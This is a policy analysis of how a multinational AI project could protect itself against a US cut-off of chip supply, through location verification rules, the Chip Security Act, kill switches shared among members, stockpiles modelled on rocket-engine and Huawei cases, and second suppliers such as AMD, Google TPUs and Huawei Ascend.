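On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within US limits on sales to China. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking chips and said American experts considered tracking and remote shutdown technology mature, but it published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* recounts, Nvidia replied that its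 chips have no kill switches or backdoors. It argued that both are a bad idea, mainly because a hidden control is a weakness that hackers would eventually find.

Nvidia's denial is probably true of the chips it has sold so far. Chinese engineers have had them for years, with strong reasons to look for a switch and publicize it, and a discovery would ruin Nvidia's business abroad. But such a search can take a long time. In 2022, trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag would not start after servicing at independent workshops. The train operators' contractor hired hackers, who spent months examining the software. They reported finding code that locked a train if it had stood for some time at a competitor's workshop. Newag denies adding the code.

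More important for a joint project, the denial cannot cover firmware that Nvidia has not written yet. Only Nvidia can sign an update, and a government might pressure it to sign a harmful one. The operator still decides whether to install it. A careful project would try each update on a few machines first and keep the old version, but known security holes would stay open on the other machines while it waited.

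### How Nvidia checks a chip's location

The usual method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light, *c*. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply, and the server measures the delay. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2. A reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometers of the server, and in practice nearer, because signals travel about a third slower in optical fiber. GPS would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data center.

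Transformer reports estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 such servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, is tiny compared with the price of the chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's precision at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The method can confirm that a chip is in the right part of Germany, but it cannot show who is using it.

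Nvidia began offering its own monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install a small program that sends data to a portal hosted by Nvidia. Nvidia said at the launch that installation was optional and that the program could not change how a GPU operates. The source code is public, so customers can check what the program does. Nvidia explained in May 2026 that the program collects data on the servers, GPUs and network, and that the service suggests repairs. The service can also verify that a chip is running approved firmware, though Converge Digest notes that this works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation.

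Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is becoming less voluntary. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software from companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs, known as "neoclouds". Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software so far monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to a company that refused. A sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia told Martin that his firm would gladly adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for their chips.

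A joint project run by governments might rent capacity from a neocloud, or act like one by renting out its own spare capacity. Proving where its chips are would do it little harm, because it has no wish to hide its sites. Sharing health data is riskier, because it would show a company under US law how many of the project's accelerators still worked and which faults its technicians could not fix. A supplier state would want that information before deciding whether a cut-off was worthwhile. A cut-off would also end the portal's repair advice just when the project most needed it, so its staff would need to have already learned to diagnose faults without the portal.

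### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and there is a bipartisan companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

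This doesn't have to involve changing the chip. The bill's definition includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies, and location signals as options. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it.

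The requirement covers "a foreign country," allied or not, so the project's sites in Germany or Japan would fall under it even though they need no export license today. Chips already in place would be exempt until they were moved or changed owners. Companies would have a reasonable time for repairs, then have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if the mechanism still could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. A long network failure in Hamburg could therefore lead to a report to BIS. The report would not stop the chips from working, but it might give BIS a reason to block the next shipment.

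Supporters of the bill say it does not require a kill switch. Transformer agrees, and the duties Rehman quotes are about verifying and reporting. But Commerce would also have two years to study "enhanced" mechanisms and up to two more to require any it found appropriate. The quoted wording does not obviously exclude a mechanism that limits what a diverted chip can do. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks would apply by the end of 2027 and enhanced ones possibly as late as the end of 2030. A project buying chips over four years, as Leicht proposes, could end up with some chips under each set of rules. Rehman wants Commerce to move much faster and wants inspections to be unannounced, as nuclear inspections can be.

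The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach it and two other chip bills to the defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. House Republicans then released their text of the defense bill, dated December 8. According to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), the text would limit shipments of certain chips to China to half the volume sold to users in the United States, and would forbid licenses for the most advanced chips to companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The RIA Novosti report does not mention location tracking. The House had yet to vote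 on that text, so the Chip Security Act was still a proposal.

One of the other two bills, the MATCH Act, would affect members that make chipmaking equipment. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, and that allies would have 150 days to align their own export controls with American ones. The Netherlands would be a founding member of Forethought's project and would face this deadline from its largest partner.

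### A kill switch for every founding member

Some writers want kill switches because they distrust the supplier state. Forethought's proposal would give all nine founding members kill switches to guard against American defection, for example if the US government took over the data centers once the project had created AGI. The model's weights would also be encrypted, with each founder holding a part, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them.

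The switches might work against a sudden seizure. Any one of eight governments could stop the machines before the United States got much use out of them, and American officials would know this beforehand. But the switches would be in buildings on American soil, under the control of the government they are meant to restrain. If that government prepared a seizure in secret, it could disable the switches first. The encrypted weights seem to offer stronger protection because the missing parts would be in other countries.

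The switches would be much less useful against an ordinary supply cut-off. If the United States refused to license new chips, its partners could threaten to turn off the American half of the project, but carrying out the threat would destroy their own investment without getting them any chips. The US government could also use its own companies' data centers instead.

The United States would gain the power to shut down working accelerators in Germany or Japan, which export law does not give it. The project's foreign data centers would then be as exposed to a sudden American order as Fable 5 was in June 2026.

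Forethought does not say whether a single government could use the switch alone. Suppose one could, and each of the nine founders had a 1% chance per year of stopping the project, whether through a quarrel, a mistake or a stolen password. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one founder would do so would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6% a year, and about 36% over five years. Requiring two founders to act together would reduce the yearly chance to about 0.3%. Real risks are not independent, since one crisis could alarm several governments at once, but this requirement would still prevent any one government, including the US government, from stopping the project by itself. If the US attempted a takeover, any two of the eight partners willing to act could stop it.

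One member government might still need to act alone in an emergency, such as a model behaving dangerously. The members could let any one government pause the machines for a day or two, but require a second to agree before the pause is extended. A short pause would lose little work, because a training job can restart from its last saved copy. This works only if the switch cuts power or halts jobs at the data center and doesn't lock the chips. A lock inside the chip would need firmware signed by Nvidia, and the members would have no good way to check that nobody outside the project also held a key.

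## How much time would a stockpile buy?

A joint AI project that bought 10% more accelerators than it needed could probably replace broken ones for more than four years. The same reserve would last only three to seven weeks if the project used it to expand its computing power as fast as the leading American companies do.

### What to store

Spare parts are the cheapest thing to store. They include pumps, power supplies, transceivers, NVLink switches and a few accelerators to swap into broken servers. They keep the existing machines running but add no computing power, and most become useless when the project replaces the machines they fit.

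Idle reserve chips are complete accelerators that the project stores so that it can expand after a cut-off. They cost as much as working chips. The project also needs a building with enough power ready for them, or it could lose a year connecting them. Storage protects them from wear, but this prevents few losses because only about 2% of working chips fail each year.

With early delivery, the project buys the same chips sooner than planned and uses them immediately. If a cut-off comes, it still has nearly all of them and has already had use of them. But it has to pay earlier and gives up the better chips it could have bought by waiting. Early delivery is still usually better than keeping chips idle in reserve, which makes sense mainly for repairs or when chips arrive before the grid connection.

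High-bandwidth memory and unfinished wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into individual chips) cost less than finished accelerators, but they are useful only if someone will turn them into accelerators. For an Nvidia design, Nvidia and TSMC would have to do this, and the US government could stop both. Memory made for one generation of accelerator often does not fit the next. Stockpiling these parts suits an organization that designs its own chips and has a manufacturer willing to finish them.

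### Twenty-four rocket engines

The best example of a stockpile that worked is that of United Launch Alliance (ULA), an American company whose Atlas 5 rocket uses a Russian engine, the RD-180. In 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, the United States had 15 of these engines and expected five more by October, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Atlas 5 flew nine times that year, so the 20 engines were about a two-year supply.

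Congress then told the Pentagon to stop using rockets with Russian engines, and allowed it to award contracts for Atlas 5 launches only through 2022, SpaceNews reports. ULA began developing a replacement rocket, Vulcan, with American engines, but kept buying Russian engines in the meantime. Tory Bruno, its chief executive at the time, sped up the last deliveries, which arrived in 2021. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, ULA had 25 Atlas 5 missions left and all the engines for them in its Alabama factory, according to Spaceflight Now's *ULA*.

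On March 3, 2022, after one more launch, the Russian space agency announced that it would no longer service the 24 RD-180s still in the United States (Republic World (2022)). Aviacionline's *Russia halts shipment of rocket engines to the US* (2022) relays figures from the agency's head, Dmitry Rogozin, of 122 engines delivered and 98 used. The remaining 24 were exactly enough for one per mission, although Bruno said ULA also had spares. Bruno would have liked to keep the Russian manufacturer on a retainer for questions and repairs, but he was confident that his engineers could manage without it.

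The last military Atlas 5 flew on July 30, 2024 (Klotz, *Final NSSL Mission Flies On Atlas V, Fulfilling Decade-Old RD-180 Ban*). After the 110th launch, scheduled for July 2, 2026, ULA would have six rockets left, all reserved for Boeing's Starliner crew capsule (Spaceflight Now, *Live coverage*, 2026). NASA hopes to fly astronauts on one of them in mid-2028 (Spaceflight Now, *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year*, 2026). If that happens, the stock will have lasted more than six years.

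The stockpile also protected ULA against problems with the replacement rocket, Vulcan, which did not fly until January 2024. While Vulcan was grounded in July 2026 for an investigation into an anomaly, ULA could still launch satellites for Amazon with a stockpiled engine.

However, ULA's task was easier than a joint AI project's would be. It had already sold every remaining Atlas 5, so it knew exactly how many engines it needed. An RD-180 bought in 2021 will also be as useful in 2028 as it was on delivery, whereas a fixed stockpile of chips would fall further short as the AI project's need for computing power doubled every nine months.

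### The Antares rocket

Northrop Grumman, which delivers cargo to the International Space Station, was cut off at the same time with far less in reserve. Its Antares rocket used two Russian RD-181 engines and a first stage largely built in Ukraine. Antares carried no military payloads, so Congress had not forced the company to find another engine, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Northrop Grumman Finds Non-Russian Alternative for Antares*.

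In *US launch providers eyeing Russia-Ukraine situation*, a Northrop manager called "buying ahead" the best protection. The company had done so for only two flights. That covered its existing contract, but NASA ordered six more missions in March 2022, according to Spaceflight Now's *Northrop Grumman says it has backup plan for ISS resupply* (2022).

Northrop used its last set of engines in August 2023, 17 months after the cut-off. In August 2022 it had hired Firefly Aerospace, an American startup, to build a new first stage with engines still under development (Euronews (2022)). GeekRadar's *Cygnus has a Falcon 9 ride* (2026) reports that the new rocket still had no flight date more than four years later.

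Northrop kept flying cargo because it could buy launches from its competitor SpaceX. It first bought three, and another went up on November 29, 2026 (Dodson (2026), in *NASA Science, Cargo Launch Aboard Northrop Grumman CRS-25*). This second source served the same purpose for Northrop as the stockpile did for ULA. Without SpaceX, Northrop's reserve would have run out at least three years too early.

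### Huawei's chips and memory

Huawei is a closer parallel, because it had to stockpile chips. In April 2018 a US denial order nearly put its Chinese rival ZTE out of business. Huawei began building up stocks, and when the US government added it to the Entity List in May 2019, it reportedly had up to a year's supply of its most important components. Its inventories grew by 73% in 2019, to about 167 billion yuan ($24 billion). In May 2020 Nikkei reported that Huawei had as much as two years' supply of some American chips for servers and base stations.

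That month the US government extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips. It gave factories until mid-September to deliver chips already in production, and Huawei took as many as it could get from TSMC. The grace period helped Huawei a great deal, so a supplier state that knows this history might not offer another.

The market research firm Counterpoint estimated that Huawei's stockpile of advanced phone processors lasted until about the third quarter of 2022. Huawei stretched the supply over those two years by selling far fewer phones. It shipped about 240 million in 2019 and roughly 35 million in 2021, a drop partly due to the sale of its cheaper brand, Honor. Revenue from its consumer business halved in 2021. By the time a Chinese factory made a comparable processor in 2023, Huawei had been without one for about a year.

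Its telephone network business did much better, with revenue falling only about 7% in 2021. A base station sells for far more than a phone and the company needs far fewer of them, so a modest stock of chips lasted a long time.

Huawei later did the same with memory for its own AI accelerators. In December 2024 the US government announced controls on exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, which took full effect about a month later. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had collected about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, which was enough for 1.6 million of its accelerators. Huawei also had large numbers of processor chips that TSMC had made for an intermediary, apparently without knowing where they would go. Memory then became the scarcer part, and SemiAnalysis expected it to run short around the end of 2025.

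A joint project could copy the memory purchases but not the disguised orders at TSMC. It would also have trouble copying Huawei's retreat from the phone market, because a project that gave up most of its output would no longer be at the frontier.

### How to calculate the time

Suppose a project needs *N* chips on the day of the cut-off and holds *S*, counting both the chips in use and those in reserve. Its need grows by a factor *g* each year, and a share *f* of its chips fails each year. After *t* years it needs *N* × *g*^*t* chips and has *S* × (1 − *f*)^*t* left. The reserve runs out when the two are equal, at time *T*:

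*T* = ln(*S*/*N*) / ln(*g*/(1 − *f*))

The table uses a failure rate of 6%, the lower of the two pessimistic rates from Meta's Llama 3 training run.

| Yearly growth in need (*g*) | 10% more chips than needed | 50% more | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 18 months | 6.6 years | 11 years |
| 1.3 | 3.5 months | 15 months | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 6.5 weeks | 6 months | 11 months |
| 4 | 3.5 weeks | 3 months | 6 months |

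The failure rate matters much less when growth is fast. Without growth (top row), cutting the rate from 6% to the more likely 2% would make a 10% surplus last 4.7 years instead of 18 months. With fourfold growth (bottom row), the same cut would make a doubled stock last only five days longer.

Large reserves also add little time for their size. To last two years with threefold growth and 6% failures, the project would have to start with about ten times as many chips as it needed. No government would pay for that, and if one did, the project's researchers would quickly find uses for the extra chips.

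### Which growth rate applies

CNAS estimates that production of AI computing power is growing more than threefold a year, and the total bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory more than fourfold. Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for newly sold chips equals growth of about 2.5-fold a year. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At CNAS's threefold rate, a project with twice the chips it needed would fall behind in about seven months.

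Most of this growth comes from making more chips, but newer chips are also faster. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which came out a little over two years earlier. That is an improvement of nearly 1.5-fold a year, so even if a competitor only replaced its chips with the same number of newer ones, the project would need *g* of about 1.5 to keep up.

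A project with a more modest goal could manage with a smaller stockpile. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If the members only wanted to match last year's best model, they could train theirs on the machines they had and might need no reserve for growth. However, CNAS points out that more efficient models have not reduced the industry's total demand for chips. Companies have used the savings to build better models, and a project at the frontier would have to do the same.

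If the coalition in Leicht's plan bought its 3 million chips evenly over four years, its stock would grow by 100% in the second year, 50% in the third and 33% in the fourth. A cut-off after two years would leave it with 1.5 million chips. If it had also received the third year's 750,000 by then, it would be a full year ahead of its own schedule, though probably not of its competitors.

### Why older chips are worth less

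A reserve chip can lose value even if it still works perfectly, mainly because newer chips do more with the same electricity. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, but performs about 1.6 times as many operations per watt. An operator with a fixed grid connection can therefore get much more work from new chips than from old ones, however many old ones it has in reserve.

Another reason is that older chips have less memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a B200 has up to 192, so a model that fits on one B200 may need three H100s, which then spend part of their time exchanging data. Blackwell chips such as the B200 can also do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot. As developers design models for newer hardware, those models become harder to run on older chips.

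The rental market seems to contradict this. CNAS cites analyses by Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis in which renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier. Meta said it would keep some older data centers running longer because it could not get enough new servers. Both happened because new chips were scarce, which made old ones worth keeping. A project would face the same scarcity after a cut-off, so it should not discard its old accelerators. But its competitors would still be adding new chips.

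### The price of a 10% reserve

For Leicht's project, a 10% reserve would be 300,000 chips. At Leicht's prices, which include the data centers, they would cost $27.5–30 billion. Chips kept in storage would cost much less because they would not need data centers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, which gives $9–12 billion for the reserve. The 2026 shortage may have raised the chip price, and servers and network equipment would add to the total.

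Even so, $12 billion is only 2.4% of a $500 billion budget. A stockpile of that size could replace failed chips for about 4.7 years, assuming that 2% fail annually, which makes it cheap insurance against the loss of spare parts. It would do little to keep the project from falling behind, because it would last about seven weeks if the project's need for chips doubled every year.

The project could keep the reserve up to date by storing every new shipment and using the oldest stored chips first. With 750,000 chips delivered a year, no stored chip would be more than five months old. But the project would always be running 300,000 fewer chips than it had paid for, which would make it harder to reach the frontier.

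The project would do better to install most of the reserve and use it. On Leicht's figures, 300,000 chips would draw 500–600 megawatts. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $350–420 million a year, a small sum compared with the value of the computing. The project could keep perhaps 1% or 2% of its chips as spares for quick repairs. As chips failed after a cut-off, it would run fewer of them.

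Early delivery on a larger scale costs more. Receiving one year's 750,000 chips a year early would mean raising $69–75 billion a year sooner, including the money for buildings, which adds about $3 billion at 4% interest. The bigger drawback is that each chip would be up to a third slower than one bought a year later, if individual chips keep improving as they have. Whether early delivery is worthwhile depends on how likely the members think a cut-off is in the coming year. It probably is worthwhile for a coalition outside American control, whose risk of a cut-off rises as it succeeds.

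### Buying extra chips in a shortage

All this assumes that somebody will sell the project extra chips. Measured by computing power, 300,000 Blackwell chips equal about three weeks of Nvidia's shipments at the end of 2025, so an order of that size is conceivable. But manufacturing capacity is scarce, and CNAS reports that TSMC has already refused requests for more from Nvidia and Broadcom, two of its best customers. Analysts estimate that Google's planned production for 2026 fell from four million chips to three million. New factories take two to four years to build, and customers have already booked all of TSMC's most advanced (2-nanometer) capacity through 2028.

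Some chipmaking capacity is unavailable at any price because chipmakers commit much of it in long contracts. They are also wary of customers who order more than they need. After the pandemic, companies placed double orders to be sure of getting enough chips, and manufacturers lost heavily when real demand turned out to be lower. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said that he wants to be sure his customers' demands are real. A joint project would have to persuade its suppliers that its order for a reserve was real demand, probably by paying in advance.

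The shortage may ease. In April 2026 Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, but the head of SK Hynix has said that the memory shortage could continue until 2030. A project that waited for lower prices would be unprotected in the meantime.

An American official could also make the obvious objection that keeping 300,000 accelerators in a warehouse is a waste while chips are scarce. CNAS calls exports to allies "critical", but those exports are much easier to defend if the ally runs its extra chips than if it stores them.

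Export law also limits reserves. For now, sites in close allies can order extra chips freely. If a license were required, the project would have to justify the quantity, which would mean openly asking the supplier state for chips meant to help resist that state's pressure. A cap like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule would leave little room for a reserve. The rule would have limited most middle-tier countries to roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years, though companies and governments could get more under special arrangements.

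The exception for replacement parts would not help much, because it generally covers one-for-one replacement and exporters may not use it to send parts abroad for storage. The project would therefore have to build its reserve before a license requirement took effect. It should also divide the reserve among its sites in advance, because moving chips between them could later require a re-export license.

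The supplier state could fairly object to a stockpile of boxed chips because they are the easiest kind to smuggle. Location verification does not work on a chip that is switched off, so the supplier would have to rely on inspectors counting boxes. The members could offer such inspections in return for permission to keep a reserve, or let an international body hold it. Using the chips instead of storing them would mostly avoid the problem.

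### What Moonshot expects to lose

Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, offers a rare estimate of how losing access to chips would affect a developer with no reserve. It rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers, according to a Reuters report summarized in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the US announced its November 2026 rule on remote access (The Information, *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). It reportedly expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or longer if it loses all its overseas Nvidia chips (EconoTimes, *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI*, 2026).

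Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

These are forecasts from unnamed people, and Chinese companies have an interest in blaming Washington for delays. American developers were also making it harder at the time to train on their models' output, which could slow Moonshot too. Still, the estimate is believable, because it would fit a company that expected to lose about half its computing power and keep working with what it could rent in China.

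Leicht's coalition would start in a similar position. While it built its own data centers, it would rent chips and take over government supercomputers, at a cost of about $25 billion. An order to stop renting to the project could take away much of its computing power at once, as the June letter did to Fable's users. Stockpiled chips would be of little use without a data center to run them in, so the government supercomputers would be the project's best protection until its own data centers were ready.

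Once the project owned its machines, it would slow down more gradually than Moonshot. Suppose it takes six months to train a model and each new model needs twice as much computing power as the last. With a fixed number of chips, the next model takes a year and the one after that takes two years. If the project had doubled its chips before the cut-off, it could train one more model in six months before the same slowdown began.

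## Could a second supplier take over?

A second supplier could keep delivering for as long as the project lasts, whereas a stockpile only postpones a shortage. A joint AI project could probably replace Nvidia's chips with another American company's at a small loss of performance, if that company had enough to sell. Switching suppliers would not free the project from US law, because no company outside that law's reach makes good enough chips in large enough numbers.

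### What a second source needs

A second source is another supplier that can deliver an equivalent part if the first one stops. An accelerator is equivalent if it trains models about as fast for the same money and electricity and can run the project's software. Its maker also needs spare production capacity for a new customer. Whatever stops the first supplier must not also stop the second, so the two should be subject to different governments and use different factories.

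A substitute supplier for Leicht's coalition would have to deliver about 430,000 H100-equivalents every quarter, because the coalition would buy about 750,000 Blackwell-class chips a year, each worth roughly 2.3 H100s.

### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD's chips are the closest to a direct replacement. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compares AMD's MI350X with Nvidia's B200 at Meta, which uses tens of thousands of the AMD chips to train the recommendation models that choose which posts and advertisements users see. Across ten of these models, the AMD chips trained at 101% of the B200's speed on average, ranging from 82% to 130% for individual models.

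The comparison somewhat favors AMD. Meta ran the MI350X at 1,000 watts but limited the B200 to 750 watts, below its usual 1,000, so that it could be air-cooled. Several AMD employees co-wrote the paper. Recommendation models also differ a good deal from language models. Meta has trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs, but the paper defers performance results to later work.

Zyphra, an American AI company, provides better evidence for language models. It trained its ZAYA1 model from scratch using only AMD chips and networking. Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* that ZAYA1 performs about as well as Google's Gemma3-12B. But ZAYA1 has 8.3 billion parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of times as many. A cluster of 100,000 AMD chips might have problems that Zyphra never saw.

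Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips can both do frontier work. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses Trainium to train and run its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that Google had more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips.

AMD, Amazon and Google differ more clearly in production capacity than in performance. Leicht's coalition would need nearly twice as many H100-equivalents per quarter as AMD or Amazon shipped at the end of 2025. (Epoch AI is less sure of its figures for Amazon than for any other maker.) The coalition would need only about a fifth of the 2 million that Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026, but Google and its customers want those chips themselves.

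The project would also need a second supplier that sells its chips outright, because access to rented chips could be cut off suddenly. Google planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic from 2026, while Amazon has mostly rented out Trainium through its own cloud.

### Moving the programs

AMD's tools can automatically translate a program written for Nvidia's CUDA into HIP, AMD's equivalent. The translated program usually runs, but often slowly. One reason is that Nvidia chips execute instructions in groups of 32 threads and AMD chips in groups of 64, so a program hard-coded for groups of 32 leaves part of an AMD chip idle. Another is that Nvidia's servers connect their GPUs through a switch, which lets any two communicate at full speed. In the AMD servers that Zyphra used, each pair of GPUs has its own link of 64 gigabytes per second, and a GPU reaches its full speed of about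 450 gigabytes per second only when it communicates with all seven others at once. Zyphra therefore had to divide its training work differently.

At Meta, training on AMD chips ran up to 1.5 times as fast with tuned programs as with directly translated ones. A project that translated its programs without tuning them could therefore lose up to a third of its computing power. AI agents now do much of the translation and tuning. At Meta, they compile the translated program, read the error messages and fix the faults until it runs. Zhang and colleagues report that the agents also optimized dozens of performance-critical routines, with a success rate above 80%, in about a tenth of the time engineers would have needed.

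Moving to Google's chips (TPUs) takes "non-trivial porting effort" even for Gemma, Google's own model, according to *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026). Cheaper rental may offset part of that effort. Google's cloud charged $4.20 an hour for each TPU in that test and $11.06 for each H100, although an H100 is about twice as fast.

Developers in China have moved training programs to Huawei's Ascend chips too. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image-generating model that was trained on Ascend chips and runs on them in daily use. Adding one line of code redirected every command meant for an Nvidia chip, but the developers then had to rebuild a routine that had no Ascend version and plan the training around each chip's memory. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), developers used 128 Ascend chips to retrain all the parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large Chinese model, without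 skipping any of the 800 steps. *TrainBridge* (2026) describes AI agents that speed up training programs after such a move, though it tested them on at most eight chips.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the software for running trained models on Ascend as a separate, fast-changing program with only some of the features of the Nvidia version.

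Experienced staff may be harder to find than working software. Nvidia still dominates the research literature, so most researchers a joint project could hire will know its chips best. But Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that papers citing AMD chips nearly doubled in a year, from 251 to 472, and those citing Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213. Production capacity and export law are bigger obstacles, since porting now looks like a matter of months for a skilled team and is getting cheaper.

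### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei is the only large supplier outside the United States, and its chips are much slower than Nvidia's. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 matches about three of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs when running models and eight to ten when training them. The gap is wider in training because training depends more on raw computation and on constant communication among the chips. By this estimate, the main training run of a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend chips and could in theory take five days on the same number of GB300s.

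A large enough cluster can make up for slow chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham finds this plausible and thinks the chips were probably older Ascends or something similar. LongCat performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is well short of the frontier.

Huawei could not supply a foreign project as well as its Chinese customers. At the end of 2025 it was shipping less than a third of what Leicht's coalition would need. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company brought the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters of a year but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. High-bandwidth memory is one constraint. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing,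 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making it in volume in November 2026, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming the source.

Buying from Huawei would not free the project from US law either. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using Ascend 910 chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably used US technology to obtain them without a license. A German government laboratory might ignore the warning, but its contractors might be afraid to. The project would also depend on China as its supplier.

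### Designs from Europe, Japan and South Korea

Several companies in likely member countries design accelerators, mostly for running models rather than training them. In South Korea, Samsung makes the Rebel-Quad chip for Rebellions and supplies its memory. Rebellions' competitor FuriosaAI uses TSMC to make its chips and SK Hynix for memory, and it won the electronics group LG as a customer in July 2025 after a seven-month trial. The French company VSORA has designed a chip called Jotunn8 for TSMC to make. None of these companies has trained a frontier model on its chips.

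Japan has an accelerator designer, Preferred Networks, and is building an advanced chipmaker, Rapidus, which aims to start mass production in 2027. Rapidus relies on a manufacturing process it developed with IBM and on ASML's machines. The Japanese government does not seem to expect domestic chips to replace Nvidia's soon. Its next flagship supercomputer, FugakuNEXT, due around 2030, will combine Japanese processors with Nvidia GPUs.

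Lack of funding is part of the problem. DARE, an EU program launched in 2025 to develop European processors and AI chips, has a first-phase budget of €240 million. Leicht's coalition would spend more than that every two days on chips and data centers.

### What the candidates have in common

The table compares the candidates with Nvidia. "Indirectly" means that US law can cover the chip through the foreign direct product rule even though its designer is not American.

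| Accelerator | Under US export law? | Chip factory | High-bandwidth memory | ASML machines? | US design software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | Yes | TSMC | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Yes | Yes |
| AMD Instinct | Yes | TSMC | Samsung, Micron | Yes | Yes |
| Google TPU | Yes | TSMC | Same makers as Nvidia | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium | Yes | TSMC | Same makers as Nvidia | Yes | Yes |
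| Huawei Ascend | Indirectly; Huawei resists | SMIC; TSMC for some earlier chips | Samsung stockpile; own memory from an unnamed source | Yes, older models | Less than before |
| VSORA (France) | Indirectly | TSMC | Same makers as Nvidia | Yes | Yes |
| Preferred Networks (Japan) | Indirectly | TSMC; Samsung for a planned chip | Depends on the design | Yes | Yes |
| Rebellions (South Korea) | Indirectly | Samsung | Samsung | Yes | Yes |

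Rebellions is the most independent of the allied designers because a halt in Taiwan would not stop its chips, though an American order still could. In May 2025 the US government sent letters restricting sales of chip design software to China to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens's software business, which is German-owned but based largely in the United States. All three cut off Chinese customers until Washington lifted the restrictions in early July.

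### When one decision stops both suppliers

Suppose a project has two suppliers, each with a 10% chance per year of being unable to deliver. If the causes are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the only possible cause is a license decision that stops both, the chance is 10%, and the second supplier adds no protection.

Real cases lie in between. Let *c* be the yearly chance of an event that stops both suppliers, and *q* the chance that each one fails for reasons of its own. Then the chance of losing both is

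*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*²

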